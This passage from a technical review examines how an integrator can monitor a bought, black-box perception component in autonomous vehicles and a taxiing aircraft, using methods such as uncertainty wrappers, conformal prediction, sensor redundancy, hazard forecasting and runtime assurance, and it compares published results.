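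Engineers can train a network, rather than write rules, to recognise suspicious outputs, as Advani and colleagues did in their audit of driving models.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The unit's confidence scores are supposed to show how likely an entry on the list is to be wrong, which consistency rules do not. But Ferreira and colleagues and Schotschneider and colleagues both warn in their surveys that networks can be very confident in wrong answers. The integrator can correct the scores with its own labelled recordings, but the right correction depends on the conditions. Entries scored 0.9 might be right 97% of the time on a clear day and 80% on a rainy night.

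Uncertainty wrappers, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, take the conditions into account. They treat the component as a black box and estimate its error probability from outside. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built one for a network that reads traffic signs:

1. Run the component on labelled images and note the conditions of each, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens.
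2. Train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, to sort the images into groups with similar error rates.
3. Sort a fresh set of labelled images with the same tree, and merge groups until each has at least 200 images.
4. Calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate that holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. During operation, find the group that matches the current conditions and output its bound.

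*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is an upper bound of this kind. The bound is higher than the observed error rate because a small sample may contain few errors by luck. If a group of 200 images contains no errors, the bound is 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or about 3.4%. To lower it to 0.1%, the integrator would need about 6,900 images without an error in every group of conditions.

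The sign reader was wrong on 7.89% of single images. Groß and colleagues lowered the average error to 5.57% by taking a majority vote over successive images of the same sign. They then built a wrapper for the vote that also considered how many earlier answers agreed with the vote's result. This wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases.

The guarantee would probably be weaker on the road. The rain, haze and seven other defects in the images were artificial, so the strength of each was known. A vehicle has to estimate it from a rain sensor or the image itself. The calibration images also came from only 392 series, each used in 28 versions. Versions of the same series are not independent, so the true error rates are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent images.

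An integrator can choose which failure the wrapper estimates the probability of. If the failure is that the list omits a pedestrian, the wrapper might output a bound of 2% for rainy nights, and the vehicle could drive more slowly in those conditions. But the wrapper gives every rainy night frame the same bound, so it cannot identify the frames where the list omits one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a component's single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any model and needs only labelled examples that played no part in training it. An integrator could apply it to the distances that the camera unit reports:

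1. Measure the true distance of n pedestrians, here 99, whom the unit has reported.
2. For each, calculate the error, which is the absolute difference between the reported and the true distance.
3. Choose the share α of future distances that may fall outside the range, here 10%.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 90th, say 1.8 metres.
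5. Add and subtract this error from each new distance. A pedestrian reported at 18 metres is then between 16.2 and 19.8 metres away, and the planning software can brake for the shorter distance.

The guarantee is

P(true distance lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 old pedestrians and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds regardless of how the network works or how the errors are distributed.

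The 90% figure is an average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 99 pedestrians, the true share of distances inside the range will usually be between 83% and 95%, and more examples narrow this spread. Successive frames of one person do not count as separate examples, because their errors are similar.

The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose that 90% of the calibration pedestrians appeared by day, and that the range contains the true distance for 95% of these daytime pedestrians but only 45% of those at night. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. If half of the pedestrians in winter appear at night, coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%. The guarantee no longer applies because the winter pedestrians are not exchangeable with the calibration examples, and the method gives the integrator no warning of this.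 An update to the camera unit's network can have the same effect.

The integrator can calibrate day and night separately if it has enough examples of both, but it cannot do this for every possible condition. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual input.

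A range around a reported distance does not help if the model fails to report a pedestrian at all. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines which conformal methods for detectors count missed objects. Methods that check only detections matched to real objects do not count misses. In a study of railway signals, the method was to enlarge the detected boxes until they covered enough of the real signals. It could not reach its target for two of the three detectors, because an image with no detection has no box to enlarge.

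The alternative is to calibrate the confidence threshold, below which the detector drops its candidate boxes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* does this with a loss of 1 for any image in which the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are real objects, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the integrator tests three thresholds on 999 labelled frames and wants the average loss on new frames to be at most 5%. The calculation adds one imaginary failure, to allow for the new frame:

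| Threshold | Frames with too few boxes | (Failures + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 12.1% |
| 0.3 | 70 | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4.1% |

Only the 0.1 threshold meets the target. This lower threshold lets through more false boxes, and the method sets no limit on these. Since the loss only counts boxes, a false box can offset a missed pedestrian. The full method also checks where the boxes are.

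If the camera unit drops boxes that score below 0.3 before it sends the list, the integrator in this example cannot get below 7.1%, however many frames it labels. The supplier could solve this by also sending the low-scoring boxes, without revealing anything about the network.

### Repeated queries

An integrator that can feed images to the component can run it on several slightly altered copies of one frame, for example a little darker, shifted by a few pixels or mirrored. If a pedestrian scores 0.91, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.90 on four copies, the answer is stable, while scores of 0.62, 0.15, 0.58 and 0.20 are a warning. The alterations must not change the right answer, so mirroring is suitable for pedestrians but not for a "turn left" sign.

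Comparing the unit's outputs for a frame and altered copies of it can reveal some missed objects. If the unit reports no one in the original frame but detects a pedestrian in a brighter copy, the integrator learns that someone may be there. If the unit misses the pedestrian in the original and every copy, its outputs agree and the check raises no alarm.

Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a classifier's output probabilities before and after altering the image. They designed it to detect deliberate attacks on image classifiers, including ones for traffic signs. Attackers often have to tune their changes to an image precisely, so a further alteration can undo the effect. Ordinary errors, such as missing a pedestrian in a dark coat, may be much more stable when the image is altered.

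*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) points out that computation rises in proportion to the number of runs, so repeated queries have the same timing problem as Monte Carlo dropout. The integrator could speed up the component with better hardware only if the supplier provides code for that hardware. If the component is a sealed camera unit, the integrator cannot alter the images. Successive frames already provide slightly different views of the same scene, but the integrator cannot choose how they differ.

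### Substitute models

An integrator could also run the supplier's component on many images, record the outputs and train its own network to reproduce them. The integrator can read this substitute model's weights, activations and gradients, so any of the white-box monitors will run on it.

The substitute has to copy the component's rare errors, and a high rate of agreement does not guarantee that it will. Suppose the camera unit fails on 0.1% of frames and the substitute gives the same answer as the unit on 99%. The two then differ on 1% of frames, ten times as many as the unit gets wrong, so the substitute could be right on every frame where the unit fails. A monitor on the substitute may therefore miss the unit's failures and raise alarms about inputs that the unit handles well.

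Imitation is also harder when the integrator receives only the finished object list. A list with one class and one score per object contains less information about how the network classified each object than the full set of class probabilities, and none about the boxes the network dropped. The substitute needs computing power in the vehicle, and the integrator must retrain it whenever the supplier updates the unit.

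The supplier's licence may forbid all of this. Licences often ban reverse engineering, and some ban using a product's outputs to train another model. An integrator would need permission before starting.

A substitute may be more useful for testing. Attackers use substitutes to design altered images that fool a network whose internals they cannot see, because such images often fool similar networks. With the supplier's consent, an integrator could use the same approach to find inputs on which the real unit fails. The integrator can check each candidate on the real unit, so a poor substitute wastes effort but does not produce false results.

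### Objects that the component never reported

Most of these checks only work on objects the unit has listed. If it never reports a pedestrian, there is no speed to check, no score to calibrate and no distance to put a range around.

| Check | Other errors that it misses | Pedestrian never reported |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency rules | Steady errors, such as distances that are always 3 metres too long | No alarm |
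| Uncertainty wrapper | Differences between frames with the same conditions | A general warning in poor conditions |
| Conformal range | Changes in conditions since calibration | No range |
| Repeated queries | Errors that survive every alteration | Alarm only if an altered copy reveals the person |
| Monitor on a substitute | Errors that the substitute does not copy | Alarm only if the substitute finds the image unusual |

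A detector's confidence in the objects it reports also does little to reveal the ones it missed. In *TRIM*, the detector's highest confidence score was worse than chance at revealing missed objects, and averaging it over four frames lowered the AUROC slightly further, to 0.423. With thresholds chosen on separate data, both versions caught about 95% or more of the error frames, but they also raised an alarm on almost every good frame.

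### Comparison with a second source

Because a second sensor collects its own evidence, it can reveal a pedestrian whom the camera unit never reported. The agreement rule from Kang and colleagues compares detections from a laser scanner and a camera. It projects each box from the scanner's detector onto the camera image and checks whether a camera box overlaps it. Each laser box without a match adds one to the severity score.

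The integrator has to align the two sensors in space and time. If the scanner's reading is 50 milliseconds older than the image, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has moved 0.7 metres between the two. The sensors may also have different ranges and fields of view, so a disagreement near the edge of either sensor's range is not necessarily an error.

A second detector on ordinary camera images is cheaper than a scanner. Yang and colleagues found that different detectors often miss different objects, so a second detector can help even when it has the same view as the first. Engineers can also compare two outputs of one network. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor for a network that estimates both the distance and the class of every pixel. The outline of a car should appear in the same place in both outputs and in the image, and the monitor uses mismatches to detect attacks. But an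 error in the network's early layers can affect both outputs in the same way.

When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Pasquale Antonante, Luca Carlone and colleagues study this as a question of diagnosability, an idea they adapted from research on multiprocessor computers. A system is κ-diagnosable if comparisons among its parts always identify the faulty ones when at most κ are faulty. In the classic model for processors, this takes at least 2κ + 1 parts, so two sources are not enough to identify a single fault, but three can be.

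Suppose the delivery vehicle has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, each with its own pedestrian detector, and a pedestrian is in the road:

| Who misses the pedestrian | Camera and laser | Camera and radar | Laser and radar | Conclusion by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree | Pedestrian ahead |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera is wrong |
| Camera and laser | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Radar is wrong |
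| All three | Agree | Agree | Agree | Road is clear |

The third conclusion is false because the two faulty sources agree and outvote the radar, which is right. The last row has no disagreement, so there is no alarm.

The vehicle does not always need to identify which source is wrong. It could brake whenever any source reports a pedestrian, which would be the right decision in the third row. However, it would also brake needlessly more often. If each of the three sources falsely reports a pedestrian on 0.5% of frames, and the false reports are independent, at least one does so on about 1.5% of frames.

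### Shared causes

The value of a second source depends on how often both sources fail at once. Suppose the camera unit misses 1% of pedestrians and the laser scanner's detector misses 2%. If the misses are independent, 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of pedestrians are missed by both, or 200 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of pedestrians appear in rain, and that rain raises the miss rates to 10% and 20%. The overall averages are still 1% and 2%, so the rates in dry weather must be lower:

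- Camera: (1% − 0.05 × 10%) / 0.95 ≈ 0.53%
- Laser: (2% − 0.05 × 20%) / 0.95 ≈ 1.05%

Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the joint rate is now

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.0053 × 0.0105 ≈ 0.105%.

About 1,050 pedestrians in a million are now missed by both the camera and the scanner, roughly five times as many as before, and 1,000 of them are in the rain. The scanner catches only about 89% of the pedestrians the camera misses, instead of the expected 98%. An integrator that knows only the two average miss rates cannot tell these situations apart.

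Groß and colleagues observed a similar effect in successive images from one camera. Their sign reader was wrong on 7.89% of single images. If errors were independent, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would be about 1 in 100 billion. But the majority vote was still wrong on 3.69% of signs after ten images. Rain or a dirty lens affects the whole sequence, so errors tend to occur together. Multiplying the individual error probabilities therefore made the system highly overconfident. Using the largest of them avoided this but overestimated the risk in most cases. Separate sensors probably share fewer causes of error, since fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera may hardly affect a radar.

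Besides weather, gaps in training data can cause two detectors to fail together. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor does not help with familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images. Two detectors trained on similar scenes may both fail on the truck, even if one uses a camera and the other a laser. An integrator that buys both from the same supplier may not know how much training data they share.

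Good sensors are also of little use if the software combines their outputs badly. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe the Uber test vehicle that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Different sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing how it classified her and so failed to predict her path. A rule about changing classes could have raised an alarm, but a rule that only compared whether the sensors had detected something would have missed the problem.

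An integrator can measure joint misses on its own recordings without access to the networks, but it needs many labelled pedestrians in the right conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.02%, it needs about 15,000 pedestrians with no joint misses. In the example with rain, 750 of these would appear in the rain, and about 15 of them would be joint misses, so the test would reveal the problem. If the integrator recorded all 15,000 in dry weather, it would expect fewer than one joint miss and would have a better than 40% chance of finding none and wrongly concluding that the two sources fail independently.

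## Forecasting danger for the whole system

The monitors described so far judge the perception component. An integrator can instead monitor whether the vehicle is about to break a safety requirement, whatever the cause. Sharifi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car whose detector mistakes a horse-drawn carriage ahead for a truck. The class is wrong, but nobody is in danger as long as the car keeps a safe distance from the carriage.

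### Component errors and hazards

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to an accident. The delivery vehicle can have a component error without a hazard, and a hazard without a component error:

| | No danger | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Object list right | Empty road | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van, too close for the vehicle to stop |
| Object list wrong | Carriage listed as a truck, at a safe distance | A pedestrian in the vehicle's path is missing from the list |

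A perfect monitor of component errors would raise an alarm in both cases in the bottom row, while a perfect hazard monitor would do so in both cases in the right-hand column. The hazard monitor would not raise a needless alarm about the carriage, but it would raise one for the pedestrian behind the van, even though the camera unit made no mistake.

The same error can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at the next. For example, if the perception model wrongly reports a truck and the road ahead clears, the planning software may accelerate the vehicle too early because it predicts that the truck will speed up. A hazard monitor therefore needs information about the vehicle's situation as well as the perception model's outputs.

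### From a safety requirement to a forecast

Sharifi and colleagues' main case is the taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. They turn this requirement into a safety metric, a number that measures how close the system is to breaking it:

y = |d| − 5,

where d is the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline in metres. At 3.8 metres, y is −1.2 and the aircraft meets the requirement. If y is zero or more, the aircraft has broken it.

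A neural network then forecasts this metric for the next few seconds. Its inputs are recent values of the metric, recent outputs of the perception component, and the scenario (the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting position and heading). The monitor raises an alarm if the largest forecast value is zero or more.

The perception network's outputs help forecast danger because they determine how the aircraft will steer. Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres to the right of the centreline and drifting outwards. If the network correctly estimates 4 metres, the controller will steer back. If it estimates 0.2 metres, the controller will hardly react and the drift will continue. The aircraft's past positions may be identical in both cases, so they may not be enough to predict which will happen.

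A single best forecast would often be too optimistic, so the forecaster predicts quantiles of the metric's probability distribution. The true value should stay below the 0.995 quantile with a probability of 99.5%. The most successful forecaster learns the quantiles from a loss that penalises errors unequally. For a quantile q, a forecast that is 1 metre too low adds q to the loss, and one that is 1 metre too high adds 1 − q. With q = 0.995, these penalties are 0.995 and 0.005, so the network learns to err on the high side.

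A forecast can be worked out by hand if a simple formula replaces the neural network. Suppose the aircraft was 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0 metres from the centreline in the last three seconds, so that y was −1.6, −1.3 and −1.0. The formula continues the drift of 0.3 metres a second and assumes that the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres for each second ahead. The 0.995 quantile of a normal distribution lies 2.58 standard deviations above the median.

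| Seconds ahead | Median of y | Standard deviation | 0.995 quantile of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

The largest median is −0.1, so a monitor that used the median would not raise an alarm. The largest value in the last column is 0.67, so the cautious monitor does. Under these assumptions, the aircraft has a 37% chance of being at least 5 metres from the centreline after three seconds, a large risk that the median monitor would miss.

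Caution also produces false alarms. A monitor that uses the 0.995 quantile raises an alarm when the forecast risk at any one second exceeds 0.5%. Even with a perfect forecaster, most alarms raised at a risk of 1% would be false.

### Results in simulation

Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxi runs with TinyTaxiNet, the open-source network they used in place of Boeing's. The runs averaged about 200 seconds and totalled roughly 111 hours. A sampling method spread the runs evenly over the range of each scenario condition. The aircraft also had to keep its heading within 5 degrees of the centreline's direction.

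For their second case, Sharifi and colleagues used recordings from an earlier study in which a Dave-2 network steered a simulated car. The car drove 31 laps in clear weather and in fog, rain and snow of increasing intensity. They cut the laps into 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds, about 51 minutes in total. The car had to stay within 5 metres of the centre of the track.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models. Three of them, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, MQCNN and Seq2Seq, forecast all the coming seconds at once. The fourth, DeepAR, forecasts one second at a time and uses each forecast to make the next, so its errors can accumulate. It also receives no outputs from the perception component, and they included it as a strong baseline. The forecasts covered three seconds, which they took as the minimum time a person needs to react at about 50 km/h.

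The Temporal Fusion Transformer gave the best overall results at this horizon:

| Requirement | Quantile | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's distance from the centreline | 0.5 (median) | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| Aircraft's heading | 0.5 (median) | 0.618 | 0.804 |
| | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.308 |
| Car's distance from the track's centre | 0.5 (median) | 0.627 | 0.880 |
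| | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.605 |

For heading, moving from the median to the 0.995 quantile raised recall by about half, but more than two-thirds of the alarms were then false. Sharifi and colleagues regard false alarms as an inconvenience that might delay flights, and missed violations as the greater danger. This ranking is reasonable for an aircraft that can stop on a taxiway, but less so for a car on a motorway.

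DeepAR also caught almost every violation of the distance requirement at the 0.995 quantile, but it raised about 19,900 false alarms, compared with 4,000 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. This may be because the Temporal Fusion Transformer receives the component's outputs. But the two models also differ in design, and for the car their precision was almost the same (0.610 and 0.605). Retraining the Temporal Fusion Transformer without the component's outputs would show how much they contribute.

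At a 12-second horizon, accuracy was generally lower and DeepAR did best. A fitted decision tree showed that the taxiing monitor was least accurate on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. An integrator could simulate more runs in those conditions, or have a person watch more closely when they occur.

The forecasters are small enough for a vehicle. The three that forecast all seconds at once took about 2 milliseconds per forecast. Sharifi and colleagues compare this with the limit of 10 milliseconds per cycle for planning and control software in an autonomous car racing competition. DeepAR reached that limit at the 12-second horizon and exceeded it when it also used a longer history. Peak memory use was at most 700 megabytes, 17.5% of the memory on Nvidia's smallest embedded graphics processor. However, the team measured these times on a data-centre processor, so a vehicle's computer would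 probably be slower.

### How much early warning the results demonstrate

The nearly perfect recall for distance may be largely due to violations that had already begun. Each test case is a three-second window, which counts as a violation if the aircraft is at least 5 metres from the centreline at any point. The published error counts and precision imply about 49,000 violation windows, or roughly 47 for each of the 1,040 or so runs (52%) that had any. Successive windows start one second apart, and the part of each run used for testing lasted only about 40 seconds on average, so the aircraft must have been too far from the centreline for most of that time.

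This fits the paper's observation that, in many simulations, the network mistook an imaginary line more than 5 metres to one side for the centreline, and the aircraft kept following it. A monitor could get these cases right by predicting that an aircraft that is too far out now will be too far out in the next three seconds. This rule would miss only the three windows before each new crossing of the 5-metre limit. If each of the 1,040 runs had one crossing, it would miss about 3,100 of the 49,000 windows, giving a recall of about 94%.

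The Temporal Fusion Transformer missed only 17 windows on average. This would be impressive if there were a thousand new crossings, since the model would have anticipated nearly all of them. But if most aircraft were already beyond the limit when the test began, its recall is weak evidence that it can give early warning. The published results do not separate new crossings from aircraft already beyond the limit, and the comparison includes no simple rule as a baseline.

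Heading is a more informative test because its violations were brief. About 2,270 windows contained a violation, or five per affected run, and even a one-second violation appears in three windows. The forecaster caught about 2,100 of these windows and raised about 4,800 false alarms. If the test covered a fifth of every run, it raised one false alarm every 17 seconds of taxiing on average.

The forecasters would probably perform worse on new runs than they did in testing, because their training and test data came from the same runs. Sharifi and colleagues used the first 70% of each run for training, the next 10% for choosing the settings and the last 20% for testing, and they retrained the chosen model on the first 80% before the test. This order prevents a forecaster from being trained on later parts of the run it is tested on. But the training data still shows the same aircraft as the test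 data, in the same light and under the same clouds, drifting towards the same side. An integrator should also hold back complete runs for testing, because every real drive will be new to the monitor.

Another weakness of the driving results is the small amount of test data. Each of the 175 episodes lasts 17.5 seconds, of which only about 3.5 seconds are left for testing. The reported recall and error counts imply about 150 windows with violations, so a few unusual episodes could change the figures noticeably.

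Sharifi and colleagues also compare the four forecasters only with one another. They do not test them against ThirdEye, a white-box monitor that uses the steering network's gradients, although their driving recordings come from a study of it. Their results therefore do not show whether a forecaster without access to a component's internals predicts danger as well as a monitor with access.

### What the integrator must provide

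The forecaster is attractive to a buyer because it needs neither the component's internals nor its training data. It does need a current measurement of the true safety metric. In the experiments, the simulator supplied the exact position. Sharifi and colleagues suggest satellite positioning for a real aircraft, and a front radar to estimate the time to a collision for a car. They consider needing this measurement a mild restriction, because engineers should define safety requirements in measurable terms anyway.

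This restriction is serious for the delivery vehicle. Suppose the vehicle must stay at least two seconds away from hitting a pedestrian. If the integrator calculates this time from the camera unit's list and the unit misses a pedestrian, all recent values of the metric look safe, and the forecaster has no basis for predicting danger. The integrator needs another source for the metric, such as a laser scanner that can detect pedestrians. A good scanner could also warn of the pedestrian directly, so the forecaster's benefit is a warning a few seconds earlier.

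The monitor also needs an accurate satellite receiver on the aircraft. If the receiver is wrong by 2 metres, the metric may read −1 when the true value is +1. An aircraft with a receiver accurate enough to avoid this might not need to steer by camera. The camera may still be needed where the satellite signal fails, such as near buildings, but the monitor would fail there as well.

Like Torfah and Seshia's method for learning the operational design domain, the forecaster requires the integrator to run the supplier's component in a simulator. Collecting a data set as large as the one for taxiing would take more than a hundred hours of simulated operation, and the integrator would have to collect it again whenever the supplier changed the network.

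### Predicting disengagements from test drives

An integrator with a test fleet can instead learn from disengagements in real driving. These occur when a safety driver takes over because the car is in difficulty, or when the car's own safety system hands control back. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to predict disengagements from the vehicle's motion and the number of objects it had detected. They used three months of data from BMW research vehicles and report an accuracy of more than 80% up to seven seconds ahead.

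The method treats the whole car as a black box. It uses the disengagements as labels, so it needs no simulator and no measurement of a true safety metric. The integrator of the camera unit can itself count the objects on the list and record the vehicle's speed.

Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, extended the work to about six months of test drives around Munich. For the predictor based on the vehicle's motion alone, he collected the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second sequences of normal driving. The network received the speed, steering angle, angular speed, and forward and sideways acceleration, recorded ten times a second. He also built predictors that use other information:

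| Information used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle's motion | 78–79% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Images from the front camera | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

A car's planned paths can reveal trouble before its motion does. Ten times a second, the planning software calculates where the car should be over the next three seconds. If the plan switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right and back as the car approaches, something is probably wrong, even though the car is still driving straight. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* presents a predictor that uses these planned paths and was trained on more than 2,600 disengagements. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* combines motion data with camera images.

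The accuracy figures come from test sets in which half of the sequences end in a disengagement. Seven seconds ahead, the combined predictor caught over 86% of disengagements, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%. If one in 1,000 ten-second stretches of ordinary driving ended in a disengagement, only about 0.6% of the predictor's alarms would be correct, and the driver would get a false alarm about once a minute.

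Kuhn's analysis of the motion predictor's mistakes suggests that it partly learned where disengagements tend to happen. The car drove more slowly before disengagements than in normal driving, and the predictor came to treat low speed as a warning sign. It tended to miss disengagements at unusually high speeds and to raise false alarms when the car drove normally but slowly. It also had difficulty with left turns. Comparing each disengagement with normal driving at the same speed and on the same kind of road would be a harder and more useful test.

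Disengagements are also an imperfect label for danger. Kuhn notes that not all of them would have ended in a crash, and a cautious driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one. When the car's own safety system triggers the disengagement, the predictor partly learns to forecast an alarm the car already has. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software with recorded disengagements, first tries to separate casual disengagements from those the software caused. It correctly identified 92.5% of 2,400 frames from casual disengagements. An integrator could use a similar filter before training a predictor, but the training data would still contain no examples of dangers that neither the driver nor the car noticed.

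### Runtime assurance

A prediction improves safety only if the system can respond in time. Kuhn cites evidence that a driver who has not been watching the road may need up to half a minute to regain control, far longer than the three or seven seconds of warning these methods provide. An automatic response can be much faster.

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex component that engineers cannot fully verify, and switches to a simpler trusted one before the system becomes unsafe. An early form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

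1. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal conditions.
2. A simple controller, which engineers have verified thoroughly, can keep the system safe but performs less well.
3. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover.

The last condition determines how early the switch must happen. At 50 km/h, a delivery vehicle that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If the switch takes a tenth of a second, the vehicle travels another 1.4 metres. The decision module must therefore act while the pedestrian is at least 17.5 metres away, because at shorter distances even a perfect braking controller could not stop the vehicle in time.

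The standard ASTM F3269 defines an architecture of this type for aircraft. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) presents a version for the taxiing task. A monitoring tool called R2U2 receives signals from the aircraft and the perception network, along with trustworthy external data such as pilot input or readings from redundant sensors. It typically checks its rules once or ten times a second. If an important rule fails, a switch replaces the network's output with that of a fallback, or the aircraft stops and contacts a remote operator.

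One rule requires the network's estimated distance from the centreline to stay within a fixed range. Another raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and does not fall to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds, so that brief errors cause no alarm. He et al. choose such limits using simulations. With a limit of 40 feet (about 12 metres) on the distance from the centreline, about half of the simulated runs succeeded, and runs that started left of the centreline did better than those that started right of it. The monitor can also read the network's internal values, but an integrator can check both rules without them.

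### A trusted controller with the same perception

Verifying the fallback controller does not help if it relies on the same faulty perception. The taxiing aircraft already has a very simple controller. It steers in proportion to the estimated errors:

steering = −(k₁ × estimated distance + k₂ × estimated heading error),

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers. Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, but the network has locked on to a false line directly ahead. Both estimates are zero, so the steering command is zero and the aircraft stays 6 metres off. An engineer could prove that the controller always brings the *estimated* distance back to zero, and the proof would be correct. A second controller with the same inputs would do the same. The rule that limits the estimated distance would also raise no alarm, since an estimate of zero is well within its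 range.

The delivery vehicle has the same problem. Its emergency controller may reliably brake for every pedestrian on the camera unit's list, but if the list omits someone, neither the decision module nor the emergency controller will respond to that person. The verification covers the step from the list to the brakes, but the error occurs earlier.

A different source of information changes the outcome. Fremont and colleagues, for example, gave the steering controller the aircraft's true position instead of the estimates from Boeing's network. For runtime assurance, an integrator has to give both the monitor and the fallback a source that does not depend on the bought component. The last section's warnings about shared causes also apply to this source.

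Some fallbacks need little perception. The aircraft could stop if no other aircraft is close behind. Dead reckoning, which He and colleagues also mention, estimates the aircraft's current position from its last known position, speed and heading. It works only for a limited time. If the aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second and its heading is wrong by 1 degree, it drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres a second. Starting on the centreline, it would reach the 5-metre limit after 57 seconds. If dead reckoning starts from the faulty network's last position estimate, the aircraft may already be beyond the limit.

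## Does missing access make monitoring worse?

Missing access matters for safety only if monitors that read a component's internals catch failures that other monitors miss. Early comparisons on simulated cars suggested they do. A more careful test in 2026 found no benefit for two driving models, but it did not cover missed objects, which are the camera unit's most dangerous errors.

### Early evidence in favour of access

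Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, presented a monitor of the same name that examines which parts of the camera image influence a steering network. For each image x, it computes the gradient of the steering angle f(x) with respect to every pixel:

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x.

The result is an attention map, which is brightest where a small change in the image would alter the steering most. Gradients can differ sharply between almost identical images, so the monitor adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps. In normal driving, the bright areas follow the edges of the lane. Before a failure, some of the attention may move to the background. One of the two best versions of ThirdEye raises an alarm when the map changes unusually much from one frame to the next. This version needs the network's gradients and training images, but it does not retrain the network.

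Stocco and colleagues compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which judges the camera image by how well an autoencoder can copy it. The test consisted of 51 simulated laps in bad weather or darkness and 20 laps in sunshine. In the sunny laps, the steering networks had deliberate faults, such as wrongly labelled training data. The car left the road 349 times, and the team checked for alarms in each of the three seconds before it did. They scored the monitors by F₃, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight:

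F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R).

ThirdEye had an average F₃ of 85%, with 99% recall and 44% precision. SelfOracle's average was 57%.

The paper probably overstates this lead. It gives SelfOracle an F₃ of 33% in severe weather, but the precision of 23% and recall of 87% in the same row give about 68%. Averaging over several weather conditions could explain some of the difference. However, the same F₃ values also appear for a second version of SelfOracle with different precision and recall, which suggests a copying error. If 33% were replaced with 68%, SelfOracle's average would be about 69%, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16.

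Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) repeated the comparison in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* and added Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. They used the same collection of simulations but matched the length of the test windows to each recording's frame rate instead of always using 15 frames. They also reported each monitor at its best alarm threshold. The table shows F₃ in per cent for both studies.

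| Study and monitor | Severe weather or darkness | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ThirdEye | 80 | 80 | 96 | 85 |
| 2022, SelfOracle | 33 (probably 68) | 69 | 69 | 57 |
| 2024, ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| 2024, SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| 2024, dropout with 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| 2024, ensemble of five networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |

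In the second study, SelfOracle did better than ThirdEye on average. The choice of windows and thresholds therefore affects the ranking as much as access does. But in both studies, ThirdEye was clearly better when the steering network was faulty. The weather was normal in those laps, so there was little in the images to trigger an alarm from SelfOracle.

The ensemble did better still, and an integrator may be able to build one without access to the component. Grewal and colleagues trained the ensemble's networks on more than 32,000 images of normal driving, then apparently ran them on recordings of the faulty networks' drives. If so, the ensemble detected trouble without examining the network that failed, perhaps because its networks' outputs differed once the car had drifted into an unusual position. An integrator can collect suitable training data for steering by recording a human driver,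 but for the camera unit, people would have to mark the pedestrians in every image.

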